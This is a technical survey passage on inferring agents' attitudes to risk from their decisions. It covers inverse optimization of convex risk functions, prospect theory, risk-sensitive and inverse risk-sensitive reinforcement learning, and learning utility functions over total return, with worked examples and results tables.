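*Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (Li, 2016) handles gaps in the evidence differently. Li starts with a reference risk function, such as CVaR, and looks for the closest function that makes all the observed decisions optimal. The distance between two functions is the largest difference between the scores they give the same loss. Where the decisions reveal little, the estimate stays near the reference, whereas the half-space method would infer an agent who guards against every possibility. Li's method is safer if the reference is a reasonable guess, but an observer could mistake that guess for something the decisions revealed.

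Li also allows a wider class of attitudes, the convex risk functions. These must be monotone, and the risk of a mixture of two losses must never exceed the same mixture of their risks. They don't have to be positively homogeneous, so the class includes entropic risk. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) notes that entropic risk lacks this property and is therefore not coherent. An entropic agent therefore has no envelope for the half-space method to recover.

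There are infinitely many convex risk functions, but Li shows that the search reduces to a finite convex program for many common references, including CVaR. The program needs scores only for the losses that the agent chose, those in any direct comparisons it made, and those that define the reference. Each loss also has its own weights on the events, and these weights are probabilities if the risk function is translation invariant. The weights must be consistent with a single convex function, and each observed decision must have the lowest expected loss under its own weights. The half-space method uses the same optimality condition when it balances the slopes.

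The observer can also require law invariance, which means that two losses with the same distribution get the same score whatever events produce them. One decision about a 10% chance then provides information about every other 10% chance. But a law-invariant model can't represent people who trust a die more than a weather forecast, whereas the half-space method can.

Li tested the approach on simulated investors who chose among five assets and whose true risk measure was entropic. The reference put a weight of 20% on the average loss and 80% on CVaR at 0.1. The program estimated a risk function from one observed portfolio, then used it to choose a portfolio for the investor. The table gives each portfolio's average score over 5,000 trials under the investor's true risk measure. Scores are losses in percentage points, so lower is better.

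| Investor's $\theta$ | Portfolio from the reference | Portfolio from the estimate | Investor's own portfolio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | −10.07 | −12.10 | −12.93 |
| 1 | −9.34 | −10.83 | −11.45 |
| 10 | −6.70 | −7.12 | −7.23 |
| 100 | −2.61 | −2.68 | −3.09 |

For values of $\theta$ up to 10, a single observation closed between 70% and 80% of the gap between the reference and the investor's own choice. At 100 it closed only about 15%. These scores use the same 30 days of returns that the investor had seen. When Li used share prices from the S&P 500 and scored the portfolios on the following 30 days, an investor with a $\theta$ of 1 or 10 would have done slightly better with the reference portfolio than with either of the others. This result reflects how poorly one month's returns predict the next month's more than it reflects the quality of the method for inferring attitudes.

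The estimated function always makes the observed portfolio optimal, but Li points out that minimising it may still give a different portfolio, because several can tie for best. The theorem by Singh and colleagues guarantees correct predictions by assuming strict convexity, which rules out ties. Portfolio losses are linear in the amounts invested, so they are not strictly convex and the guarantee would not apply.

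An observer who knows almost everything else about the agent can use a much simpler method. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider an electricity grid operator who guards against every distribution within a certain distance of the historical data. They assume that the observer has the same data and knows the operator's costs and constraints, so the observer only has to infer the distance, and one observed schedule can be enough. However, this requires that the worst case constrain the operator's decision. If the grid has spare capacity, a cautious operator and a bold one may choose the same schedule.

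## Recovering how an agent weighs gains, losses and probabilities

Some people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. An agent with a coherent risk measure, whose risk envelope contains the true odds, may buy the insurance but will never buy a ticket that costs more than it pays on average. The best-known model of people who buy both is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. It describes an attitude to risk with a few numbers, so an observer needs far less data to fit it than to fit an envelope.

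### The parts of prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe people who judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as what they have now. A loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size, which is loss aversion. Each further dollar also matters less the further it lies from the reference point, which is diminishing sensitivity. A value function with two parameters captures both:

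$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\zeta} & x\ge 0\\ -k\,(-x)^{\zeta} & x<0.\end{cases}$$

Here $k$ measures loss aversion and an exponent $\zeta$ below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity. The exponent may differ between gains and losses.

People in this theory also replace probabilities with decision weights. If a gamble has only one outcome other than zero, with probability $p$, its weight is

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\delta}}{\big(p^{\delta}+(1-p)^{\delta}\big)^{1/\delta}}.$$

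With more outcomes, the theory applies $w$ to cumulative probabilities. The weight of a loss is $w$ applied to the probability of an outcome at least that bad, minus $w$ applied to the probability of a worse one.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median $k$ was 2.25. The median $\delta$ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With $\delta = 0.69$, a 10% chance of a loss gets a weight of 17%, and a 90% chance gets a weight of 77%.

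The median student valued a 5% chance of winning \$100 at \$14 and a 95% chance at only \$78. The same student considered a 5% chance of losing \$100 as bad as losing \$8 for certain, and a 95% chance as bad as losing \$84. The students therefore sought risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided it in the other two cases. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of this pattern.

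Individual answers were much less stable than the pattern. When the same gamble came up in two sessions, the correlation between the students' answers averaged 0.55. Tversky and Kahneman also found no general trait of risk aversion, since a student who avoided one kind of risk often sought another. They warn that fitting a specific curve tests the curve and the theory together, so a poor fit may mean only that the curve was wrong.

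### An agent that learns from surprises

Prospect theory describes single choices, usually with stated odds. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, extend some of its ideas to an agent that makes a series of choices and has to learn the odds. They start from Q-learning, a standard algorithm in which the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action. After each step it computes a prediction error, the difference between how well things now look and what it expected:

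$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')-Q(s_t,a_t).$$

An ordinary Q-learner moves its estimate by a fraction of this error. The risk-sensitive one passes the error through a value function first:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\eta_t\,\big[v(y_t)-v_0\big].$$

The step size $\eta_t$ shrinks over time, and $v_0$ is an acceptance level, usually zero. The estimates settle at the values $Q^*$ for which the transformed errors average out to $v_0$:

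$$E\Big[v\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')-Q^*(s,a)\Big)\Big]=v_0.$$

This agent's reference point is the outcome it has learned to expect, so anything worse counts as a loss, even if the agent ends up richer.

Suppose the agent faces the gamble from earlier, a cost of 10 with probability $p$ and no cost otherwise, and let $c$ be the cost it learns to expect. When nothing happens, it is pleasantly surprised by $c$. When the bad event happens, it is disappointed by $10-c$. With $v_0=0$, the two balance when

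$$\frac{c}{10-c}=\left(\frac{k\,p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\zeta}.$$

If $k=1$ and $\zeta=1$, this gives the ordinary average. With $k=2.25$, $\zeta=1$ and $p=0.1$, it gives 2, as though the chance were 20% rather than 10%. Applying a curve to prediction errors therefore distorts probabilities without a separate weighting function.

However, this distortion differs from the one in prospect theory, which overweights rare events. An exponent below 1 shrinks large surprises relative to small ones, and a rare event is always the larger surprise. At $k=1$ and $\zeta=0.88$, the agent therefore underweights the rare event and expects a cost of 0.76 from the 10% gamble. Shen and colleagues found that, to overweight rare outcomes as people do, the curve has to bend the other way on both sides, with exponents above 1. They match prospect theory's own shape to Tversky and Kahneman's weighting of losses, but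 this seems to be a mistake, because those estimates overweight small chances of both loss and gain.

The table uses the 1992 medians for both kinds of agent and shows the sure cost each would accept to avoid the gamble.

| Chance of a cost of 10 | Average cost | Prospect theory | Q-learner with the same $k$ and $\zeta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 9 | 7.5 | 9.7 |

The prospect-theory agent prefers the 90% risk to a certain loss of 9, while the Q-learner prefers the certain loss. All of the prospect-theory agent's outcomes are losses or zero, so $k$ cancels out. The Q-learner has come to expect a large loss, so it counts avoiding that loss as a gain. Someone who fits the Q-learner and interprets its parameters as those of prospect theory would therefore predict the wrong choice.

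Shen and colleagues tested their model on 30 people who played a stock-market game for 80 rounds of three decisions each. In each decision, the players invested between 0 and 3 euros, and the amount determined which stock they saw next. Bold investing led to the most profitable sequence of stocks, while always investing little led to an average loss. Seventeen players mostly followed the profitable sequence, six mostly followed the losing one, and seven had no clear preference.

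The researchers compared an ordinary Q-learner with two alternatives, a risk-sensitive model that applies a curve to prediction errors and a model that applies the same kind of curve to the rewards themselves. They used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that is lower for models that fit better and higher for models with more parameters. Compared with the ordinary Q-learner, the curve on prediction errors lowered the score by 500, while the curve on rewards lowered it by only 23. This is good evidence that a distorted view of the money doesn't by itself explain the players' choices. Brain scans taken during the game also support the risk-sensitive model, since activity in several regions tracked its values but not those of the ordinary Q-learner.

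For most players, the fitted exponents were below 1 for both pleasant and unpleasant surprises. Shen and colleagues regard this as consistent with prospect theory. The curve does have the shape prospect theory describes, but in this model exponents below 1 tend to make players neglect rare events.

### From behaviour to the value curve

Shen and colleagues fitted their model by maximising the likelihood of each player's choices. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, developed a gradient method for the same kind of agent, with guarantees that the gradient can be calculated. To adjust the parameters in small steps, an observer must know that the agent's values exist and how they change with the parameters.

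Shen and colleagues had proved that the agent's estimates converge to $Q^*$ under two main conditions. First, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, with step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. Second, the slope of the value function must always stay between two positive limits. Prospect theory's value function breaks the second condition when its exponent is below 1, because its slope is infinite at zero and approaches zero for large gains and losses.

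Ratliff and Mazumdar repair the steep part by shifting the curve slightly. For gains, their smoothed version is

$$v(y)=k_+(y+\epsilon)^{\zeta_+}-k_+\epsilon^{\zeta_+},$$

with a mirror-image formula for losses that has its own $k_-$ and $\zeta_-$. With an exponent of 0.88 and $\epsilon=0.01$, the slope at zero is about 1.5. The flat part does no harm if rewards are bounded, because prediction errors then stay within a range where the slope cannot fall to zero. Within that range, each round of updating brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed proportion, so they all approach the same $Q^*$.

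The journal version, *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2019), corrects the range, which was too narrow in the first version. It also weakens the guarantee from convergence with certainty to a high probability that the learner's estimates come close to $Q^*$ and stay there.

The observer assumes that the demonstrator has finished learning and applies the softmax rule to $Q^*$, with $\beta$ standing for $1/\lambda$, the inverse of the noise level. For parameters $\theta$, the method minimises the loss

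$$\ell(\theta)=-\sum_{(s,a)}\frac{n(s,a)}{N}\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $n(s,a)$ counts how often the demonstrator took action $a$ in state $s$, out of $N$ observations. The loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities are as close as the model allows to the observed frequencies.

To find the slope of this loss, the observer needs the derivative of $Q^*$ with respect to each parameter, written $\phi(s,a)$. The transformed errors average out to $v_0$ whatever the parameters are, so the derivative of that average must be zero:

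$$E\Big[\frac{\partial v}{\partial\theta}(y)+v'(y)\,\big(\gamma\,\phi(s',a^*)-\phi(s,a)\big)\Big]=0,$$

where $a^*$ is the best action in the next state. The first term is the direct effect of bending the curve, and the second carries the effect back from later states. Like a Bellman equation, this one can be solved by repeated updating. It holds for almost all parameter values, the exceptions being points where $Q^*$ has a kink, for example because the best next action switches.

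The observer then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss and repeats. The loss can have several local minima, so Ratliff and Mazumdar start from five random points and keep the best result.

### Tests on simulated agents

Ratliff and Mazumdar first tested their method on a grid with a rewarding exit worth 1, a harmful exit worth −1, and squares worth 0.1 or −0.1 in between. An agent moved in its chosen direction 93% of the time and in each of the seven other directions 1% of the time. They simulated agents with five styles of behaviour, from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse, and fitted a curve to 1,000 trajectories from each. In another test, they used 10,000 trajectories from one loss-averse agent and also fitted curves of the wrong type.

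The second test used real prices and travel times for a car journey across Washington, D.C., at five in the morning. The simulated passenger could accept the current price or wait, while the price multiplier varied between 1.0 and 2.2. Waiting carried a fixed penalty, and the passenger's satisfaction with the ride declined over time. A passenger still waiting at the end had to take the ride.

The table gives the average total variation distance between the agent's true policy and the fitted one. A distance of 0.015 means that the fitted policy misplaces 1.5% of the probability across actions in an average state.

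| Test | Agent's value curve | Fitted curve | Average distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, five styles | Prospect | Prospect | 0.015 to 0.047 |
| Grid, five styles | Smoothed prospect | Smoothed prospect | 0.010 to 0.013 |
| Grid, five styles | Entropic | Entropic | 0.0003 to 0.0022 |
| Grid, one loss-averse agent | Prospect | Prospect or smoothed | 0.015 |
| Grid, one loss-averse agent | Prospect | Entropic | 0.054 |
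| Car journey, three styles | Prospect | Prospect | 0.006 to 0.013 |
| Car journey, three styles | Prospect | Smoothed prospect | 0.007 to 0.011 |
| Car journey, three styles | Entropic | Entropic | 0.0009 to 0.0014 |

The entropic curve is easiest to fit because it has only one parameter. It did worst on the loss-averse agent, since it can't bend one way for gains and the other for losses. It still predicted that agent's most likely path correctly, so an observer who checked only the path would have had no reason to reject the curve.

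In further simulations on the grid, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trajectories, so halving it takes about four times as much data. This is close to the rate Ratliff and Mazumdar derive. The rate matters because datasets of people's decisions over time are usually small.

These tests are easier than the name of the method suggests. The observer knew the rewards and the transition probabilities. Ratliff and Mazumdar also fixed the discount factor at 0.95, $\beta$ at 4, and the reference point and acceptance level at zero, so only the parameters of the value curve had to be estimated. They list estimating the reference point and acceptance level as an open problem.

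The distances also compare only policies, and different parameters can produce the same policy. With an acceptance level of zero, doubling both $k_+$ and $k_-$ doubles every transformed error. Transformed errors that averaged zero before still do, so $Q^*$ and the choice probabilities stay the same. An agent with $k_-=2$ and $k_+=1$ is therefore indistinguishable from one with $k_-=4$ and $k_+=2$, and only the ratio of the two parameters can be inferred. This problem does not arise in Shen and colleagues' game, because the players were still learning and the size of $k$ affected how fast they learned.

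### Trading the curve against the reward

If the observer has to infer the reward too, a curved value function and a rescaled reward can explain the same choices. Suppose the commuter can risk a jam that lasts 10 minutes or take a detour that adds a known delay. The observer doesn't know whether the commuter minds a minute in a jam more than a minute of driving. Consider two settings:

- The value curve has $k=2.25$ and $\zeta=0.88$, and a minute in a jam is as bad as a minute of driving.
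- The value curve is a straight line with $k=1$, and a minute in a jam is as bad as 1.71 minutes of driving.

The table shows the longest detour, in minutes, that each commuter would take to avoid the risk.

| Chance of a jam | Curved value, ordinary reward | Straight value, rescaled reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 30% | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 9.7 | 15.4 |

If the records cover only mornings with a 10% chance of a jam, the two commuters have identical choice probabilities for every detour, so more data cannot distinguish them. Varying the chance between 1% and 30% helps only a little, because the detours they would accept then differ by at most about 15 seconds. Their choices differ clearly when a jam is nearly certain, but few commuters keep using a road like that.

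Having few parameters is still an advantage. Shen and colleagues could estimate six parameters for each player from 240 decisions, which would be too few decisions to estimate an arbitrary risk measure. But the precision of these estimates comes partly from the assumed shape of the curve, and it disappears if the observer lets the rewards vary as well.

### Inferring the reward as well

In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020) treat the rewards as unknown, in a game where two simulated people leave a room by different doors without colliding. Each player reasons to a limited depth. A level-1 player assumes the other will give way, and a level-2 player assumes the other is at level 1. Both players apply prospect theory's probability weighting to what the other might do. The observer has to infer each player's level and 25 reward values, along with the weighting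 parameter.

The same probability weighting has opposite effects at the two levels. Level-1 players become more careful and collide less often because they underestimate the high chance that the other will yield. Level-2 players overestimate the small chance that the other will yield, so they become bolder and succeed less often. An observer therefore can't infer anything about probability weighting from a player's caution without also working out what that player expects of the other.

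From 100 simulated demonstrations, the method identified the level correctly 86% of the time for one player and 92% for the other. Its inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.87 and 0.89, compared with 0.62 and 0.46 for a risk-neutral method. The risk-neutral method also didn't model limited reasoning and treated the other player's path as known in advance, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from modelling attitudes to risk.

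Tian and colleagues used strong restrictions to keep the problem manageable. They fixed the exponent of the value function at its true value of 0.7 and made every reward at least 1, so loss aversion played no part because the players never experienced a loss. Raising every reward by the same amount doesn't change the choices of a risk-neutral agent in an endless task, but here it can, because it moves the outcomes to a flatter part of the value curve. The proof that the gradient calculation converges also requires the highest reward to be below about 1.4 divided by the discount factor, which leaves little room between the highest and lowest rewards.

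The Stanford AI Lab proposes using prospect theory to model people who work alongside robots, and reports that this makes the collaboration safer and more efficient. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when a robot learns a person's reward with the wrong model of how that person treats risk.

In the simulation, a robot moves among pedestrians and chooses from seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The simulation runs each action 50 times per scene and records five features of the result. The true reward weights clearance from pedestrians at 0.10, making them change course at −0.20, progress at 0.30, smoothness at 0.05 and collisions at −0.25. A simulated teacher then compares pairs of actions and is more likely to prefer the one it values more highly.

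One teacher maximised expected utility, another used prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters, and a third used a stronger version with exponents of 0.8, loss aversion of 3 and more distorted probabilities. Two learners received the comparisons. One assumed expected utility and estimated only the five weights, while the other estimated the weights and the prospect-theory parameters together.

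Tung and colleagues measured regret in scenes that neither learner had trained on. Regret is the value to the teacher of its own preferred action minus the value to the teacher of the action the learner picked. With the expected-utility teacher, the learner that assumed expected utility had lower regret, because the other learner had to estimate parameters it didn't need. With both prospect-theory teachers, the learner that assumed prospect theory had lower regret, which fell steadily as it saw more comparisons. These results are averages over five runs.

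The size of the distortion helps to explain this result. Suppose one simulation in 50 (2%) ends in a collision. If a collision is the worst outcome and counts as a loss, the weighting function in this study gives it a weight of about 8% for the second teacher and 14% for the third. A learner that assumes expected utility can match this only by treating collisions as several times as bad as they are for the teacher, and it will then be too cautious where collisions are more likely.

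Tung and colleagues suggest that the prospect-theory learner can separate the reward from the attitude to risk. Their regret figures don't establish this, because a learner can still choose the right actions if its errors in the weights and in the attitude cancel out, as happens with the two commuters' settings at 10%. Comparing the learned weights with the true ones would test the claim directly. The matched learner also had the right family of curves for its teacher. It would not have this advantage with people, whom the researchers have not yet studied.

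## Recovering a utility function over total return

A risk-sensitive Q-learner reacts to each surprise as it comes, so its choice depends only on the state it is in. People who take risks with money often also consider how much they have already won. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model a demonstrator who does this. The demonstrator takes $H$ steps, adds up the rewards without discounting, and follows the policy that maximises the average utility of the total:

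$$\pi^E\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,E^{\pi}[U(G)],\qquad G=\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_h(s_h,a_h).$$

The utility function $U$ only has to be continuous and strictly increasing, so the agent may be risk-neutral ($U$ is a straight line), risk-averse ($U$ flattens out) or risk-seeking ($U$ steepens).

### Why past winnings matter

Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a person choosing between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if their wallet is empty, and to gamble if they have already collected €1,000.

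If the odds are even, a square-root utility produces this behaviour. For a person with no money, the sure €50 has a utility of 7.1 and the gamble has an expected utility of 6.1. With €1,000, the values are 32.4 and 32.8. This person starts to gamble at €6.25, whereas someone with a logarithmic utility, which bends more sharply, would start at €50. The switching point is therefore evidence about the shape of the curve. Agents with a linear or exponential utility never switch, because the money they already have doesn't change which option scores higher.

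A Markovian policy, which depends only on the current state and step, can't represent the switch. In another of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, a coin toss gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses between a sure 0.5 and a 65% chance of 1. The agent is nearly indifferent between returns from 0.5 to 1.5 but values a return of 2 much more, so it should gamble only if it already has 1. This policy gives an average utility of about 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, while every Markovian policy gives 2.6. The paper puts the gap at 0.5, but the equation meant to produce that figure has no real solution. Adding one step to the example would be enough to bring the gap to 0.5.

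To find the best policy, Lazzati and Metelli use a method that Bäuerle and Rieder published in 2014. It enlarges the state to a pair $(s,y)$, where $y$ is the reward collected so far, and applies the utility only at the end:

$$V_H(s,y)=\max_a U\big(y+r_H(s,a)\big),\qquad V_h(s,y)=\max_a\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}\big(s',\,y+r_h(s,a)\big).$$

In the enlarged problem, the best action depends only on the current pair, so ordinary planning works. But with 4 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, there can be about 5 billion possible totals by the last step, so Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to a grid. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the grid spacing is 0.01, this leaves only about 900 totals.

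When the reward is unknown, an observer can't simply add the running total to the state and apply an existing IRL method, because the observer can't compute the total. The observer would have to store the whole history instead.

### When utility has no effect

If the result of every action is certain, each policy leads to one known total. Every increasing $U$ ranks these totals in the same order, so the agent picks the largest. Records from such an environment can help an observer infer the reward, but they contain no information about the shape of $U$. That limit applies only if the agent never makes mistakes. A softmax agent's mistakes would depend on the gaps in utility between options, although an observer would still have to separate the shape of $U$ from the noise level.

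Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three inverse problems. The observer may know the reward and want the utility, know the utility and want the reward, or know neither and want both. Ordinary IRL is the second problem with a linear utility. They solve the first, which they call utility learning, and regard it as a step towards the third.

The third is harder because, as with the entropic agent, a risk-neutral agent with rescaled rewards can make the same one-off choices as an agent with a curved utility. When rewards arrive over several steps, how they add up gives the observer more information, but a reward that is the same for every action still fits any policy and any utility. Assuming a known reward is reasonable in a game played for money, but much less so for a driver in traffic.

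### The utilities that fit

Adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number changes no choices. Lazzati and Metelli therefore fix $U(0)=0$ and $U(H)=H$, with each reward between 0 and 1. The feasible set contains every utility under which the demonstrator's policy is the best possible:

$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{U:\;E^{\pi^E}[U(G)]=\max_{\pi}E^{\pi}[U(G)]\Big\}.$$

They illustrate it with a two-step problem in which the demonstrator picks one of two actions. The first leads to a return of 2 with probability 0.1, 1.5 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.4. The second leads to 1.5 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. The demonstrator picks the first, so

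$$0.1\,U(2)+0.5\,U(1.5)+0.4\,U(1)\;\ge\;0.8\,U(1.5)+0.2\,U(1).$$

This simplifies to $U(2)-U(1.5)\ge 2\,[U(1.5)-U(1)]$. Raising the return from 1.5 to 2 must add at least twice as much utility as raising it from 1 to 1.5. No increasing linear or concave function satisfies this, so a single choice rules out both risk neutrality and consistent risk aversion.

Since $U(2)=2$, the only unknowns in the inequality are $U(1)$ and $U(1.5)$, and many pairs of values satisfy it. One agent might have $U(1)=0.1$ and $U(1.5)=0.5$, and another might have $U(1)=1.9$ and $U(1.5)=1.92$. If we offered them a sure return of 1 or a coin toss between 0 and 2, the first would choose the toss and the second the sure return. We can't tell from the original choice how the demonstrator would respond, because neither action could lead to a return below 1.

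### Where compatible utilities disagree

An observer might use a recovered utility to predict the demonstrator's behaviour, imitate it, or judge how good another policy would be for the demonstrator. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a utility from the feasible set can fail at each of these, even if the observer knows the demonstrator's policy and the environment perfectly.

Two utility functions that fit the same observed choice can predict opposite choices when the gambles change. Suppose the demonstrator prefers a gamble that pays 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability to one that pays 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. With $U(0)=0$, this implies only that $U(1)\ge U(0.25)+U(0.75)$. Two curves that satisfy this both have $U(0.25)=0.01$ and $U(1)=1.99$, but $U(0.75)$ is 0.02 for one and 0.99 for the other. Now suppose the second gamble instead pays 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise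 nothing. Its average utility is 0.60 under both curves, while that of the first gamble is 0.51 under one curve and 0.75 under the other, so the curves predict opposite choices. Lazzati and Metelli also construct a case in which the rewards change but the transition probabilities do not, and two curves that differ by only 0.1 at one of the four possible returns predict different choices.

Suppose an imitator observes a demonstrator choosing a sure return of 0.5 over a 9% chance of 1. One utility function compatible with this choice has $U(0.5)=0.1$ and $U(1)=1.11$, which makes the two options almost equally good. Another has $U(0.5)=1.099$ and $U(1)=1.1$, which makes the gamble worth only 0.099. An imitator that learned the first function might always take the gamble, and would lose about 90% of the attainable utility if the second were the true one. Copying the demonstrator's actions directly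 would avoid this mistake.

The simplest case in which behaviour can't identify the demonstrator's utility function is when the demonstrator can get the highest possible return for certain, because every increasing utility function then explains its behaviour. If the highest return is 2, a return of 1 could have a utility of 0.1, 1.1, or almost any other value between 0 and 2.

### Watching the same agent elsewhere

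If the demonstrator has the same utility in several environments, the observer can keep only the curves that fit the demonstrator's behaviour in all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can identify $U$ exactly, but only under demanding conditions. The environments must have at least three states, two actions and two steps. The observer must see the demonstrator under every possible set of transition probabilities and every possible known reward. In each case it must see all the demonstrator's optimal deterministic policies, so it can tell when the demonstrator is indifferent.

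The proof uses the standard gamble, a long-established way of measuring utility. The demonstrator chooses between a sure return $g$ and a gamble that pays $H$ with probability $q$ and 1 otherwise. At the value of $q$ where both options are optimal,

$$U(g)=q\,H+(1-q)\,U(1).$$

This gives the utility of every return between 1 and $H$ once the observer knows $U(1)$. Gambles between 0 and 1 give the utilities of the lower returns in the same way.

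Finding $U(1)$ takes three comparisons, because both outcomes of a gamble share the reward from the first step, so no single gamble can have both 0 and $H$ as its outcomes. The observer compares a sure 1.5 with a gamble between $H$ and 1, a sure 1 with a gamble between 1.5 and 0.5, and a sure 0.5 with a gamble between 1 and 0. The points of indifference give three equations, which together determine $U(1)$. With $H=2$, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent when each gamble has a 50% chance of the better outcome. If the demonstrator is instead indifferent when that chance is 40% in each gamble, $U(1)$ is about 0.62 rather than 1, which indicates that the demonstrator is risk-seeking.

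The theorem therefore turns a sequential problem into a series of one-off choices. Real demonstrators seldom reveal that they are indifferent, and no observer can try every environment. But each choice at a given $q$ shows whether $q$ is above or below the demonstrator's indifference point, so a limited number of environments can narrow the range of possible curves.

### Testing a curve and finding one

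Lazzati and Metelli provide two algorithms for limited data from $N$ environments. Both algorithms require the observer to know the rewards and to be able to sample the result of any action in any state. They first estimate the transition probabilities by sampling every combination of state, action and step equally often.

CATY-UL tests whether a proposed utility fits. In each environment, it takes these steps:

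1. It adds up the rewards in each demonstration, rounds the totals to the grid, and calculates the demonstrator's average utility under the proposed curve.
2. It plans in the enlarged state space to find the highest average utility that any policy could achieve.
3. It subtracts the first figure from the second to find how much utility the demonstrator would be giving up if the curve were right.

The algorithm adds these shortfalls over all the environments and accepts the curve if the sum is at most a threshold $\Delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it correctly classifies any curve whose true total shortfall is below $\Delta-\epsilon$ or above $\Delta+\epsilon$. Testing one curve takes on the order of $(N^2H^2/\epsilon^2)\log(N/\delta)$ demonstrations per environment, so halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ requires four times as many. Guaranteeing correct answers for a whole family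 of curves at once takes a number of demonstrations that grows with $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving $\epsilon$ requires sixteen times as many. The curves must also have slopes of at most $L$, because rounding the returns could otherwise change the utilities too much.

TRACTOR-UL starts with a guess at the utility curve. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current curve in each environment, simulates that policy, and compares its returns with the demonstrator's. It lowers the utility of returns that the simulated policy reaches more often than the demonstrator does, and raises the utility of those it reaches less often. It then replaces the result with the nearest curve that never falls and is nowhere steeper than $L$. After many rounds, it averages all the curves it has tried.

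With on the order of $N^4H^4L^2/\epsilon^4$ rounds and enough data, the demonstrator's total shortfall under the final curve is at most $\epsilon$ with high probability. This guarantees only that the curve fits the demonstrator's behaviour well, so it can still be far from their true utility. Lazzati and Metelli ran the algorithm on one person's choices, starting from three different curves, and got results with similar shapes but at different heights.

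They also tested it on random simulated problems with up to 1,000 states. As the theory predicts, the number of rounds rose with the number of environments but not with the number of states or actions. But each round took longer in larger problems because planning was slower.

### Fifteen people and a money game

To see whether people behave as the model assumes, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab how they would play a game with four levels and five steps. The levels pay €0, €30, €100 and €500 per step, and players start on the €30 level. At each step, a player can collect the level's pay and stay there, take double the pay but risk a one-in-five chance of dropping a level, or collect nothing for a one-in-three chance of rising a level. The participants knew all the rules and said what they would do in 33 combinations of level, step and winnings so far.

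Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on their winnings. Lazzati and Metelli take this as evidence for their model over earlier ones, which don't allow for such dependence. The result counts against the earlier models, but it is weak evidence that people maximise the expected utility of their total return. Many other rules also depend on past winnings, and one careless answer could make a participant's choices appear to depend on them.

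A second analysis compared four utility curves. Three were the same for every participant, and the fourth came from each participant's own answers to eight standard-gamble questions. For each curve, Lazzati and Metelli calculated what fraction of the highest attainable utility each participant's policy failed to achieve. The table's last column shows the same measure for a hypothetical player who is offered a guaranteed sum but takes only half of it.

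| Utility curve | Average shortfall of the 15 participants | Shortfall from taking half of a sure sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square root (risk-averse) | 13% | 29% |
| Straight line (risk-neutral) | 28% | 50% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% | 75% |
| Own standard-gamble answers | 22% | Depends on the person |

The square-root curve seems to fit best, which suggests risk aversion, but some of this apparent risk aversion may come from the measure. A flatter curve makes any loss look smaller, so the measure favours the square-root curve even for the hypothetical player, who faces no risk. The order of the three common curves was also the same for every participant whose figures differed, as one would expect if the measure were responsible.

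The square-root curve also did better than the participants' own standard-gamble answers for 12 of the 15. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people struggle to apply their attitude to single gambles when a decision takes several steps, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. Two participants had shortfalls of at most 1% under all four curves, so their choices provide almost no evidence about which curve is right.

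### Inferring a distribution of rewards

Two other methods use the whole distribution of returns, but neither estimates the demonstrator's attitude to risk. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward for each action as random and try to recover its distribution as well as its average. Their example is a robot handling fragile objects, where the same movement can have better or worse results.

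Most IRL methods look for a reward that gives the demonstrator at least as high an average return as the learner's current policy. Wu and colleagues compare the distributions of the two returns instead, using first-order stochastic dominance. One return dominates another if, for every threshold, it is no more likely to fall at or below that threshold. This is equivalent to every non-decreasing utility function rating it at least as highly. The method penalises a candidate reward by the amount

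$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[F_E(z)-F_\pi(z)\big]_+\,dz,$$

where $F_E(z)$ and $F_\pi(z)$ are the probabilities that the demonstrator's return and the learner's return are at most $z$ under that reward. The subscript $+$ means that negative differences count as zero.

Dominance is a strong requirement for a cautious demonstrator. In the wallet example with even odds, suppose the demonstrator takes the €50 and the learner gambles. Neither return dominates the other, and the penalty is 50 even if the candidate reward is correct. The penalty falls to zero once the learner behaves like the demonstrator.

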